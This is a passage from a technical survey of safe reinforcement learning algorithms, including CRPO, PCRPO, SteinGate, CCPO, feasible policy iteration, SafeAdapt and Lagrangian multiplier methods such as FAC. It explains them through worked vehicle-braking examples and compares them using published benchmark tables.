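Either step can use a standard algorithm such as PPO or TRPO. CRPO switches back to improving reward as soon as the estimated cost is acceptable. Methods that learn a penalty weight can keep reducing cost after that, because the weight takes many updates to fall.

Their main contribution is a convergence theorem. In its simplest version, the numbers of states and actions are finite and the policy has a separate parameter for every pair. Each step follows the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient by the policy's sensitivity to its parameters. The critic must receive enough updates in each round, and the step size and tolerance must suit the number of rounds, T. With high probability, the returned policy π_out then satisfies, on average over the random choice from the list:

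R(π*) − R(π_out) ≤ K/√T and C(π_out) − L ≤ K/√T

Here π* is the best policy that meets the limit. The number K grows with the square root of the number of state–action pairs and with 1/(1 − γ)^1.5. The result holds from any starting policy, including an unsafe one.

Although the objective keeps changing, the proof shows that either the list contains many policies, in which case CRPO has taken enough reward steps to approach π*, or the listed policies are already at least as good as π* on average. Every listed policy passed the cost check, so its violation is at most the tolerance plus the error in the cost estimate.

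Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Each round also needs a number of critic updates roughly proportional to T, so the total number of critic updates rises about sixteenfold.

A second theorem covers two-layer neural networks. It assumes that the state–action features are spread out, that wide networks can represent the true value functions, and that large estimation errors are rare. The rate in T is the same, but the error has an extra term proportional to m^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the network. A network would need to be 256 times wider to halve this term. Neither theorem limits the cost of the policies the agent runs during training, so they offer little protection when it trains on a real robot.

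Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot, each with two constraints. Over ten runs, CRPO met the limits sooner than a method with a learned penalty weight, even though they had tuned that method's step size. It also kept the costs close to their limits, while the other method often overshot or undershot them.

### Adding a mixed step

CRPO can waste effort near the limit. In the two-parameter example, a reward step of (1, 0) followed by a cost step of (−1, 1) leaves the reward where it started. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) address this in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, PCRPO, adds a band around the limit where each update tries to improve both reward and cost. With a limit of 25 and a band of 5 either side, the three modes are:

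| Measured average cost | Example | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 34 | Reduce cost only |
| From 20 to 30 | 27 | Improve reward and cost together |
| Below 20 | 18 | Increase reward only |

For the mixed step, let r be the direction that increases reward and q the direction that reduces cost. If the angle between them is 90 degrees or less, PCRPO averages them. If it is larger, the directions conflict, and PCRPO first removes from each the part that opposes the other:

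r⁺ = r − (r·q / |q|²)·q
q⁺ = q − (q·r / |r|²)·r

With r = (1, 0) and q = (−1, 1), the product r·q is −1, so the directions conflict. Since |q|² = 2 and |r|² = 1:

r⁺ = (1, 0) + ½·(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)
q⁺ = (−1, 1) + 1·(1, 0) = (0, 1)

Their average is (0.25, 0.75). Its dot product with r is 0.25 and with q is 0.5. Both are positive, so a small enough step in this direction increases reward and reduces cost. A plain average of r and q would be (0, 0.5), which would reduce cost but not increase reward.

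Gu and colleagues prove only that, for smooth objectives and small steps, the mixed step increases the sum of the reward objective and the negative of the cost. That sum can increase even when the reward falls or the cost rises, and a policy that maximises it may still exceed the cost limit. The proof also doesn't cover switching between modes.

The width of the band matters because the measured cost is noisy. Suppose each batch has 20 episodes and the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the mean is then 6.7. If the errors are roughly normal, a policy with a true average of 27 gets the mixed step only about half the time, a pure cost step about a third of the time, and a pure reward step otherwise. Gu and colleagues used a band of 20 either side in their tests. The cost settled at the band's boundary when the band stayed fixed, and at the limit when the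 band shrank during training. Starting with a wide band and narrowing it therefore seems sensible, provided the batches are large enough for the final width.

A designer can also remove one mode by removing one edge of the band. If the band has no upper edge and its lower edge is the limit, PCRPO should use the mixed step above the limit and the reward step below it. The paper's prose gives a different rule for this case, but its pseudocode matches this one.

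In simulated walking and standing tasks, PCRPO achieved higher reward and lower cost than CRPO. It also outperformed PCPO and two other methods on a hopping robot with a speed limit. On a four-legged robot, it stayed within the limit and earned a reward similar to the other methods'. The cost in the walking task was the effort used by the robot's joints, not damage or falls, so the result is good evidence that PCRPO can control a total cost but weak evidence that it avoids dangerous states.

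A related method, ESPO, keeps the three modes and also changes how many samples it collects in each.

### Switching on rare, costly episodes

Every method so far switches based on average cost. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead switches based on whether the distribution of costs across episodes resembles one that the designer considers safe.

The method first divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. An episode without any cost scores 0, and one that reaches or exceeds the limit scores 1. The designer then specifies a reference distribution, which consists of an acceptable share of episodes at 0, an acceptable share at 1, and a smooth curve for the scores in between. SteinGate calculates:

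U = (expected risk under the reference) + λ·(distance from the reference)

The distance increases when there are too many violations, too few cost-free episodes, or intermediate scores that differ from the reference curve. SteinGate measures this last difference with the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which compares a set of samples with a known curve and doesn't require a formula for the distribution that produced the samples. If U is at most a chosen risk budget, the algorithm takes a reward step. Otherwise it ignores reward and reduces cost.

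In Tetteh and Fleming's example, 90 episodes are cost-free and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean cost is 10, which is within the limit of 25, so CRPO would take a reward step. Suppose the SteinGate reference allows violations in 2 per cent of episodes and sets a cost-free share of at least 30 per cent. For simplicity, let the risk be the probability of a violation and let λ = 1. The reference risk is 0.02 and the excess share of violations is 0.08, so U = 0.10. If the risk budget is 0.05, U exceeds it and SteinGate would reduce cost.

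Because of the cap, SteinGate responds to how often the policy exceeds the limit, but not to how far. If the ten costly episodes had each cost 26 instead of 100, U would still be 0.10.

Small batches are another weakness. If 5 per cent of episodes violate the limit, a batch of eight contains no violation about 66 per cent of the time. The switch can then detect a problem only from the costs of the compliant episodes. Chemingui and colleagues tried batches of 8, 16 and 32 on one driving task, and the policy remained safe with all three, although training was more variable with eight. It is unclear how well this result applies to much rarer failures.

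They also prove that an update keeps the risk within budget with high probability if the policy changes little and λ is large enough. The required λ is inversely proportional to a lower estimate of the distance from the reference, so the condition is hard to meet when the policy is already close to the reference.

SteinGate uses CPO as its underlying optimiser, so the comparison between these two is the most useful. EVO, also tested, fits a statistical model to the highest costs. The results below come from six runs per method with a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those compliant episodes.

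| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, 19.21 | 98.8%, 3.68 | 98.7%, 9.77 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, 22.86 | 99.7%, 3.23 | 99.8%, 12.65 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, 47.16 | 99.0%, 44.27 | 99.2%, 46.15 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, 18.24 | 99.5%, 15.64 | 99.7%, 16.77 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and achieved a higher return in every task. Compared with CPO, its return was only slightly lower on the circle tasks but about half as high on the goal tasks, where the robot must travel among hazards. CPO also had a different target, a limit on mean cost. Lowering that limit might produce some of the same improvement, and these figures can't separate that effect from the benefit of switching rules.

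### Changing the cost signal

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* changes the quantity that the policy tries to reduce. Its algorithm, CCPO, replaces total cost with a score for long-term danger:

F(s) = z(s) + (1 − z(s))·γ·F(s′)

Here z(s) is 0 when the state meets every constraint and approaches 1 as a violation becomes more severe, and F(s′) is averaged over the policy's actions. The formula resembles Srinivasan and colleagues' target for the probability of failure, but it measures how severe a violation is instead of only whether one occurred. The exact F(s) is zero only if the policy will never violate a constraint starting from s. The factor 1 − z(s) weakens the learning signal once a violation is severe, so the score is better suited to avoiding violations than to recovering from them.

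CCPO averages F over the starting states and calculates the direction that reduces this average. It chooses its update based on the angle between this direction and the reward direction, without a cost limit or band. If the two directions don't conflict, CCPO adds them, with a fixed weight on danger. If they do, it projects them in the same way as PCRPO. If they are almost exactly opposite, the projections shrink to almost nothing, so CCPO only reduces danger.

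CCPO also weights the two projected directions differently, making their contributions equally long. All positive combinations of these directions form a cone, which gives the method its name. In the earlier example, the weights are 0.59 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.41 for (0, 1), which gives (0.29, 0.71). This is close to PCRPO's average of (0.25, 0.75). But if the designer expresses danger in units that make q ten times longer, PCRPO's average becomes (0.25, 5.25), which is almost entirely a cost step, while CCPO's step gets longer but keeps the same direction.

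These weights allow a stronger guarantee than PCRPO's. If the objectives are smooth and the gradients exact, one sufficiently small step size makes every projected update increase reward and reduce average danger. The permitted size doesn't depend on the angle between the directions or on their lengths. If the danger gradient also stays large whenever danger is well above its minimum, CCPO reaches near-minimal danger in a finite number of steps. Real training uses gradients estimated from samples, so neither guarantee applies directly.

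In the first test, which was similar to the heavy lorry example, a vehicle had to make an emergency stop before an obstacle. After 1,600 updates, CCPO avoided a collision from all 15 starting states, and its control cost was on average 1.05 per cent above the optimum. CPO also avoided every collision, but its control cost was 39.44 per cent above the optimum. Three other methods each failed from at least one starting state.

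The authors then compared the methods on navigation tasks, with five runs each. Each cell gives the episode violation rate, followed by the return.

| Task | CPO | PCRPO | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 50.17%, 22.37 | 42.79%, 22.03 | 4.91%, 23.72 |
| CarGoal | 46.89%, 12.68 | 11.88%, 24.87 | 0.48%, 28.61 |
| DoggoGoal | 4.79%, 25.67 | 16.82%, 8.78 | 0.30%, 25.06 |
| RacecarGoal | 26.12%, 17.70 | 6.62%, 15.24 | 4.49%, 13.86 |

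CCPO had far fewer violations than CPO on every task and did better than PCRPO on both measures in the first three tasks. On RacecarGoal it was safer but had a lower return. Since CCPO differs from PCRPO in its danger signal, weights and switching rule, the table doesn't show which change mattered most. Two of the tasks resemble those in the SteinGate experiments, but the set-ups differ too much to rank CCPO against SteinGate from these tables.

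### Can a safe average hide a dangerous state?

The main objection to policy-level switching is that a policy may have an acceptable average cost and still be dangerous in particular states. Tetteh and Fleming's CPO policy on PointGoal1, for example, had a mean cost of 19, but some of its episodes had far higher costs. With a limit of 25 and a band of 5, PCRPO would update this policy with a pure reward step. The update would include data from the dangerous episodes and could reinforce whatever behavior earned reward in them.

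The opposite mistake is less serious. When a policy-level switch selects the cost-reducing update, states where no action affects future harm contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because all their actions have nearly the same predicted cost. The update doesn't aim to improve reward in those states, but it is unlikely to make the policy worse there. Policy-level switching is therefore riskiest when the measured cost is low.

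One reply is that, for some costs, only the total matters. If the limit is on a robot's energy use, as in the walking task, light use in one state can offset heavy use in another. The objection is weak in such cases but much stronger for collisions.

A designer can also make the test stricter, either by lowering the limit or by counting violations as SteinGate does. This makes a rare disaster more likely to trigger a cost step, but the disaster still has to occur in the batch. CCPO's score can give earlier warning, because it is positive before the violation happens. However, CCPO averages the score over starting states. If 1 per cent of starts have a danger score of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.01. An average of exactly zero would rule out danger from essentially every start, but a learned critic can't establish that the average is exactly zero.

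The best argument for policy-level switching is that state-level switching has problems too. A state-level switch depends on a critic that may be wrong in the states that matter, while a policy-level switch uses average cost, which can be measured by running the policy. Convergence is also harder to prove for a state-level switch. Each CRPO step improves either total reward or total cost, but a state-level switch combines parts of both gradients. The result need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, so CRPO's convergence theorem doesn't apply. Switching by state also didn't solve the problem in Tetteh and Fleming's single runs on PointGoal1.

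The objection is correct that a low average cost doesn't show that every state is safe, but that doesn't mean switching rules by state will train a safer policy. Where harm is confined to certain states, a designer could choose the rule by state and still monitor the whole policy's cost. If the critic's danger scores for a hazard are too low and the agent starts hitting it, the measured cost will still rise, and the designer can then apply a cost step to the whole policy.

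## Updating in safe states without a penalty

In safe states, a state-level switch selects the ordinary actor-critic update, in which the policy (the actor) moves towards actions that the critic scores more highly. For a deterministic policy π with parameters θ, such as w and b for the vehicle, the two steps are:

critic: move Q(s, a) towards r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))
actor: θ ← θ + η·m(s)·∇Q(s, π(s))

Here r is the reward, η is the learning rate and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The mask m(s) is 1 in safe states and 0 elsewhere. Only the actor needs the mask. A step from a safe state can end in a risky state s′, and a critic trained only on safe states would have to extrapolate to estimate the value of s′.

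Neither formula contains a cost term, so nothing in the update discourages an action that is harmless now but makes harm unavoidable later. Suppose the heavy lorry can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At 4 metres per second and 10 metres from the wall, it needs 8 metres to stop. If it speeds up to 5 metres per second, it needs 12.5 metres and will crash, yet a reward for distance covered favours speeding up. A cautious lower threshold helps if danger rises gradually, because the lorry then passes through risky states, where a penalty applies. A stricter remedy is to allow only actions that keep the agent inside the feasible region.

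### Feasible policy iteration

In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built an algorithm on this restriction. Ordinary policy iteration alternates between computing the current policy's value and choosing a better action in every state. Feasible policy iteration (FPI) adds a feasibility function F(s), which is zero where the current policy will never violate the constraint and positive elsewhere, like the danger score in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. One example is F(s) = γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation.

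Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the current policy's value, V(s) = r + γ·V(s′), in every state.
2. Compute F in every state. The states where F = 0 form the policy's feasible region.
3. Outside the region, switch to the action whose next state has the lowest F, which delays the first violation as long as possible.
4. Inside the region, switch to the action with the highest r + γ·V(s′) among those whose next state is also in the region.

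The next round recomputes the value and the region for the new policy.

The example vehicle needs only two rounds if it uses whole-metre distances and speeds of 0, 1 or 2 metres per second. Let γ = 0.9 and let the first policy always drive at 1 metre per second. It crashes from every state, so its feasible region is empty. At 5 metres, staying put leads to a state with F = 0.53, while driving at 1 or 2 metres per second leads to 0.59 or 0.66. The same ordering holds at other distances, so the second policy never moves.

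That policy is feasible everywhere and its value is zero. In round two, the learner therefore picks the highest speed that doesn't hit the wall: 2 metres per second from 2 or more metres away, 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, and 0 at the wall. This is the best safe policy. Driving at 2 metres per second from 1 metre away would have earned more reward, but step 4 rules it out.

A policy never leaves its own feasible region, so step 4 always has at least one permitted action. CPO does not guarantee this, so it needs a recovery step.

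Yang and colleagues prove two results. The first is that F never rises in any state from one round to the next, so the region never shrinks, and that V never falls inside the old region. The second concerns speed. If F* is the lowest feasibility function that any policy can achieve, then after k rounds:

max |F_k − F*| ≤ γ^k · max |F_0 − F*|

The value improves at the same rate, but towards the best return available without leaving the first policy's region. In the vehicle example, that region was empty, so the value guarantee was vacuous until round two. Yang and colleagues reply that any later policy can be treated as the first one, and that the region may be large by then. With γ = 0.99, the bound takes 69 rounds to halve.

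The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, deterministic dynamics, and tables that hold an exact value for every state. The learner must also know where each action leads.

### What the neural-network version loses

For continuous problems, Yang and colleagues combine FPI with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy. A network G(s, a) estimates the feasibility function at the next state, and a state–action pair counts as feasible when G is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a pair that leads to a violation still counts as feasible if the violation is 230 or more steps away. This approximation is reasonable only where an agent that can avoid a violation for that long can avoid one indefinitely.

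The restriction in step 4 becomes a barrier term in the policy's loss, −(1/t)·log(0.1 − G), which grows without limit as G approaches 0.1. This brings back a penalty on G, weighted by the slope of the barrier, 1/(t·(0.1 − G)). With t = 1, the weight is 10 when G = 0 and 100 when G = 0.09. Training raises t by 10 per cent every 10,000 updates, so these weights fall about tenfold after 240,000 updates. The loss as printed also adds G for every sample, feasible or not. The neural version therefore doesn't test a pure reward update in safe states.

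The theorems no longer apply either, because G can be wrong, a gradient step only partly solves each round's problem, and changing the network for one state changes its actions in others. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* adds that training a policy jointly with its reward and safety value functions can be unstable.

Yang and colleagues compared the neural version, FPI-SAC, with four other methods on four control tasks. They started episodes from a grid of feasible states and averaged the results over three training runs. Each cell below gives the share of episodes with a violation, followed by a return score. A score of 0 matches a controller that plans ahead with a model of the system, and −1 matches a random policy.

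| Method | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.17%, 0.17 | 100%, −17.56 | 0%, −0.04 | 0%, −0.06 |
| SAC, learned penalty weight | 0%, −0.20 | 0%, −0.22 | 0%, −0.59 | 8.89%, −5.81 |
| PPO, learned penalty weight | 2.78%, −1.54 | 8.70%, −0.36 | 2.90%, −0.62 | 100%, −94.34 |
| SAC, hand-written barrier | 4.17%, −0.07 | 0%, −3.84 | 8.70%, −1.34 | 31.11%, −28.43 |
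| FPI-SAC | 0%, −0.01 | 0%, −0.25 | 0%, −0.10 | 0%, −0.03 |

Only FPI-SAC had no violations on any task, and its return was close to the planner's on three of the four. On lane keeping and the pendulum, another method was equally safe and had a slightly higher return. The grids of starting states appear to be small, since 4.17 per cent is one start in 24, so the tests could have missed rare failures.

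In four grid worlds, where tables are practical, FPI quickly reached zero violations and the best return. A version with a learned penalty weight was slower and oscillated, because the weight had to grow before it could outweigh the reward. FPI removed an action as soon as its table marked it as infeasible. On four robot navigation tasks, the training curves show violations near zero, but not exactly zero.

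### Learning only from safe behaviour

FPI-SAC still needs recorded violations to train its feasibility network. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) instead confines data collection to a "feasible zone", a set of state–action pairs that satisfy the constraint and that the agent can't leave. For the vehicle, the state 1 metre from the wall is feasible, but choosing a speed of 2 metres per second in that state is not. The zone starts small when the model of the dynamics is uncertain and can grow as exploration reduces the uncertainty.

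*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) does not use a danger score. It collects all its data with a behaviour policy that it assumes stays within a safe set. This policy can be a hand-written controller with added randomness, or a network that imitates safe recordings. It can be mediocre, but it has to try a variety of safe actions.

The critic then never sees an unsafe action, so it may overrate one. Ordinary Q-learning makes this worse by training on the highest Q in the next state. Lim and colleagues use a softer target:

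target = r + γ·λ·log Σ π_b(a′ | s′)·exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ)

The sum runs over the actions available in s′, and π_b is the behaviour policy's probability of each. Suppose the behaviour policy takes action A 99 per cent of the time and B 1 per cent, and the critic values A at 1 and wrongly values B at 3. Ordinary Q-learning would use 3 as the value of s′. With λ = 1, the new target uses 1.06, and the resulting policy chooses B about 7 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, the target uses 2.54, so a small λ removes most of the protection against the critic's error.

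Lim and colleagues prove that this target leads to a single solution for Q. They give every action, including unsafe ones, a small positive probability to keep the formula defined. The final policy can therefore still choose an unsafe action if it samples actions at random.

On FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy. On CartPole with discrete actions, it reached the best possible performance, while most of the compared methods failed or were unstable. It also kept the pole closer to upright than methods with similar returns. But with continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from recordings, it performed poorly because the imitation was inaccurate. The method is therefore most useful for improving an existing safe controller.

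### How an update in a safe state reaches a dangerous one

An update at one state also affects other states, even with the mask, because every state shares w and b. Suppose the reward gradient at 5 metres is +1, so a higher speed there would increase the reward. The speed at that distance changes by 5 for each unit of w and by 1 for each unit of b. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update adds 0.05 to w and 0.01 to b.

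The proposed speed at 5 metres rises by 0.05 × 5 + 0.01 = 0.26. At 0.5 metres it rises by 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.035, although the learner used no data from that distance. In general, an update at distance d changes the speed at distance d′ by 0.01·(d·d′ + 1).

Even such a small change can make a safe policy unsafe. Under the policy u = 0.3d, the agent slows down as it approaches the wall and never hits it. This one update changes the policy to u = 0.35d + 0.01, under which the agent is still moving at 0.01 metres per second when it is touching the wall. Starting from 5 metres away, it makes contact on the thirteenth step. The contact is very gentle, but the policy's feasible region has shrunk from every distance to none. This can't happen in the tabular version of FPI, which sets the action for each state separately.

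If a batch includes enough risky and critical states, their updates can lower the speed again. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward and safety still compete whenever both train the same policy, even if the method distinguishes feasible states from infeasible ones. It uses separate networks for the two. A safety filter learns to replace harmful actions, and the task policy learns from reward alone in every state while the filter is running. The policy can then learn which of its proposed actions the filter will change and plan accordingly.

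Zhang and colleagues show that a task policy trained without a safety term can match the best return of any safe policy if its filter is perfect, meaning that the filter always keeps the agent in the feasible set and changes only actions that would take it out. Their learned filter is approximate. On a simulated humanoid walking near a protected area, they report a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and 97 per cent of the return achieved without a filter. These figures are for the policy and filter together, so they are not evidence that the policy is safe on its own.

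### Confining the parameters

*SafeAdapt* limits the parameters so reward training can continue without changing certain safe choices. For the vehicle, any policy with w between 0 and 1 and b at or below 0 avoids the wall. If the learner clips b back to 0 after the update above, the policy becomes u = 0.35d, which is faster than before and still safe.

The method applies this idea to neural networks when a policy has learned one task safely and must now learn another. It has three steps:

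1. List every critical state of the old task and its safe actions. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading straight to an unsafe state.
2. Find the largest box of parameter values around the trained policy in which every policy passes a safety test.
3. Train on the new task with PPO, and clip each parameter back into the box after every gradient step.

A policy passes the safety test if its safe actions have a combined probability above M/(1 + M) in every critical state, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. The most probable action is then safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + M) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 75 per cent.

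The policies in the box cannot all be tested one by one, so interval bound propagation passes ranges of parameter values through the network and computes a range for each output. If the lowest possible probability passes the test, every policy in the box does too. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones, especially in deep networks, so the certified box may be much smaller than the real safe set.

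The experiments used Frozen Lake with different hole positions in the two tasks. The 4×4 grid has the standard layout and the 8×8 grid has a diagonal one. The results are averages over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the comparison methods, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task but sets no hard limit on those changes.

| Grid | Method | Critical states handled safely, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Success, new task |
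|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4×4 | EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8 | Ordinary PPO | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8×8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On the small grid, ordinary PPO chose an unsafe action in only 12 per cent of critical states, yet 90 per cent of its episodes on the old task were unsafe. A few errors can make most episodes unsafe if they lie on the agent's usual route. In a second environment, an agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones. Ordinary PPO and EWC each chose unsafe actions in 7 per cent of critical states there, but none of their episodes was unsafe, so counting unsafe episodes would not have revealed these errors. SafeAdapt made no such errors in that environment and matched ordinary PPO's reward on the new task.

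The guarantee covers only the old task's hazards, and it requires a finite set of states in which every critical state has a safe action. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, but PPO samples actions at random during training. A good policy for the new task may lie outside the box, which may be why success fell to 88 per cent on the larger grid. The starting policy must already pass the safety test, so a designer would first need another method to make it safe in critical states.

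## Updating in risky states with penalties

In risky states, the update still has to increase reward while discouraging actions that raise the expected cost. The usual way to balance these goals is the Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by a weight and adjusts that weight during training.

### The Lagrangian method

The constrained problem is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ L. The Lagrangian method replaces it with a single objective:

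R(π) − λ·(C(π) − L)

The multiplier λ is zero or more. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers this objective without bound. If the policy meets the limit, the objective is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals R(π). The policy with the highest worst-case value over λ is therefore the best policy that meets the limit. To find it, the learner alternates between two steps:

policy: θ ← θ + η·∇[Q(s, π(s)) − λ·Q_C(s, π(s))]
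multiplier: λ ← max{0, λ + β·(C(π) − L)}

Here η and β are step sizes. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls while the cost is below it.

Suppose the example vehicle is 3 metres from the wall. Driving slightly faster would increase the reward value at a rate of 1 and the cost value at a rate of 0.8. With a multiplier of λ = 2, each unit of cost offsets 2 points of reward, so the combined gradient is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 and the policy should slow the vehicle down. With a learning rate of 0.01, w falls by 0.018 and b by 0.006, which lowers the speed at 3 metres by 0.06. If λ were below 1/0.8 = 1.25, the same update rule would raise the speed.

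The learner has to find the right penalty multiplier, λ, during training, and the search can make training unstable. Suppose the expected cost at 3 metres is 0.8 times the speed and the limit is 0.8, so the highest permitted speed is 1 metre per second. For simplicity, the learner adjusts the speed directly, with step sizes of 0.5 for the speed and 1 for the multiplier. It starts at 1.5 metres per second with λ = 0.

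| Update | Speed (limit 1) | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 1.33 | 0.26 |

The multiplier passes 1.25 on the second update, but the speed doesn't fall below the limit until the fifth. By then the multiplier is about twice the value needed, so the vehicle keeps slowing until it has almost stopped. The multiplier then falls to zero, and the vehicle speeds up again.

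In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability of Lagrangian methods to this delay. One remedy, the PID Lagrangian method, borrows a controller from engineering that also responds to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the ordinary update.

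### A multiplier for each state

A single multiplier sets the same price everywhere. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, replace it with a neural network that computes a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state. Their algorithm, FAC, requires the expected future cost v_C(s) to stay within the limit from every starting state where some policy can achieve this. The policy maximises the average over states of:

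v(s) − λ(s)·(v_C(s) − L)

Here v(s) is the expected return from s. The multiplier network, with parameters ξ, follows this rule:

ξ ← ξ + β·(Q_C(s, a) − L)·∇λ(s)

The rule raises λ(s) in states where the predicted cost is above the limit and lowers it where the predicted cost is below the limit. Yu and colleagues' reachability value could replace the cost value, with a limit of zero.

After successful training, the multiplier is zero where the policy stays strictly below the limit, and positive but finite where the limit prevents the policy from getting more reward. Where no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows without bound, because Q_C − L stays positive whatever the policy does and every update adds to the multiplier.

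Suppose the excess cost is 0.5 for the heavy lorry that can no longer stop, and each update adds 0.005 to the multiplier. After 10,000 updates the multiplier is 50. With the gradients from the earlier example, the combined gradient is 1 − 50 × 0.8 = −39. The reward now hardly matters at that state, which is reasonable if the policy can only make an unavoidable crash less severe. But the policy uses the same parameters in every state, so this one state can outweigh dozens of states where the lorry should drive faster. Ma and colleagues warn that repeatedly optimising such states damages performance. A designer can cap the multiplier or leave these states out of the penalised update.

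FAC therefore comes close to switching update rules by state without any thresholds. A multiplier of zero gives the plain reward update, a moderate one gives the penalised update, and a very large one gives an update aimed almost entirely at reducing cost. In practice, Ma and colleagues treat any multiplier above 2 as infinite, a cut-off they chose from the scale of the two value functions. In one test episode, the multiplier rose above 2 when moving blocks obstructed the robot, which turned and waited. Once the blocks had moved on, the multiplier fell and the robot steered around the remaining obstacles. The multiplier was zero near the destination, where the path was clear.

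The experiments compared FAC with CPO and with versions of TRPO and PPO that learn a single multiplier. In two navigation tasks, up to 10 per cent of actions could be unsafe, and an episode that exceeded this limit counted as dangerous.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
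| Point-Button | TRPO, one multiplier | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO, one multiplier | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO, one multiplier | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car-Goal | PPO, one multiplier | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

PPO's average cost on Car-Goal was within the limit, but nearly half its episodes were dangerous. FAC had far fewer dangerous episodes on both tasks but also the lowest return. It may have had fewer dangerous episodes partly because its average cost was lower, which the other methods might match with a stricter limit. FAC is also off-policy, while the other three methods are on-policy, so the multiplier network isn't the only difference between them. On each of three walking robots with a speed limit of 1.5, FAC had the highest return (1,318, 1,651 and 2,121) and kept its average speed within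 the limit.

The theory in *Feasible Actor-Critic* is less convincing than these tests. One theorem shows that, when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the safety limit from each starting state also meets it on average. The average limit therefore permits every policy that the state-wise limits permit, so its best return is at least as high. By another theorem, which relies on convexity assumptions, the best return under the state-wise limits is at least as high as under the average limit. Both results can hold only if the two best returns are equal, so the theory gives no reason to expect FAC to earn more.

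### Stabilising the multiplier network

Ma and colleagues report that FAC still oscillates, although they update the multipliers less often than the policy and start training them only once the cost nears its limit. The problem is worse when a network outputs the multipliers than when there is a single multiplier. If an update should change λ(s) by 0.1, a small gradient step on the network's parameters changes it by about 0.1·|∇λ(s)|², which may be much more or much less. The step also changes the multipliers of nearby states, and Zhang and colleagues find that safe areas beside a hazard can end up with too large a penalty. The network can also lose a penalty that is still needed, because a policy that has learned to avoid a hazard stops collecting data there.

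Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, changes both the policy update and the multiplier update. Let F(s) be the discounted number of future violations from s. The penalty in the policy's objective gains a quadratic term:

λ(s)·F(s) + (ρ/2)·F(s)²

The gradient of this penalty is (λ(s) + ρ·F(s))·∇F(s). The effective weight on cost therefore rises as soon as F does, before the multiplier changes. The full formula also stops this weight from becoming negative.

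If we add such a term to the speed example, with ρ = 1 and the excess cost in place of F, the speed rises to 1.84, dips to 0.69 and then rises only to 1.11. Without the term, it swung between 2 and 0.03.

For the multiplier, SAC-ALaM first computes the value it should have:

target(s) = max{0, λ(s) + ρ·F(s)}

It then trains the network by supervised regression, reducing the squared difference between the network's output and these targets. It does this every 200 policy updates, taking five small steps each time. The penalty factor ρ grows by 1 per cent whenever the average violation is too large, up to a maximum of 5.

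F counts violations, so it can't be negative, and with a limit of zero the targets could never fall. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues allow F to reach 0.1 by default, which prevents excessive caution and lets the multipliers decrease again.

They prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the method converges to is optimal. The proof assumes that the return is concave and F is convex in the policy, that each round's policy problem is solved exactly, and that the networks can represent every function exactly. Training a deep network doesn't meet these conditions, so the experiments are the main evidence that the method is stable.

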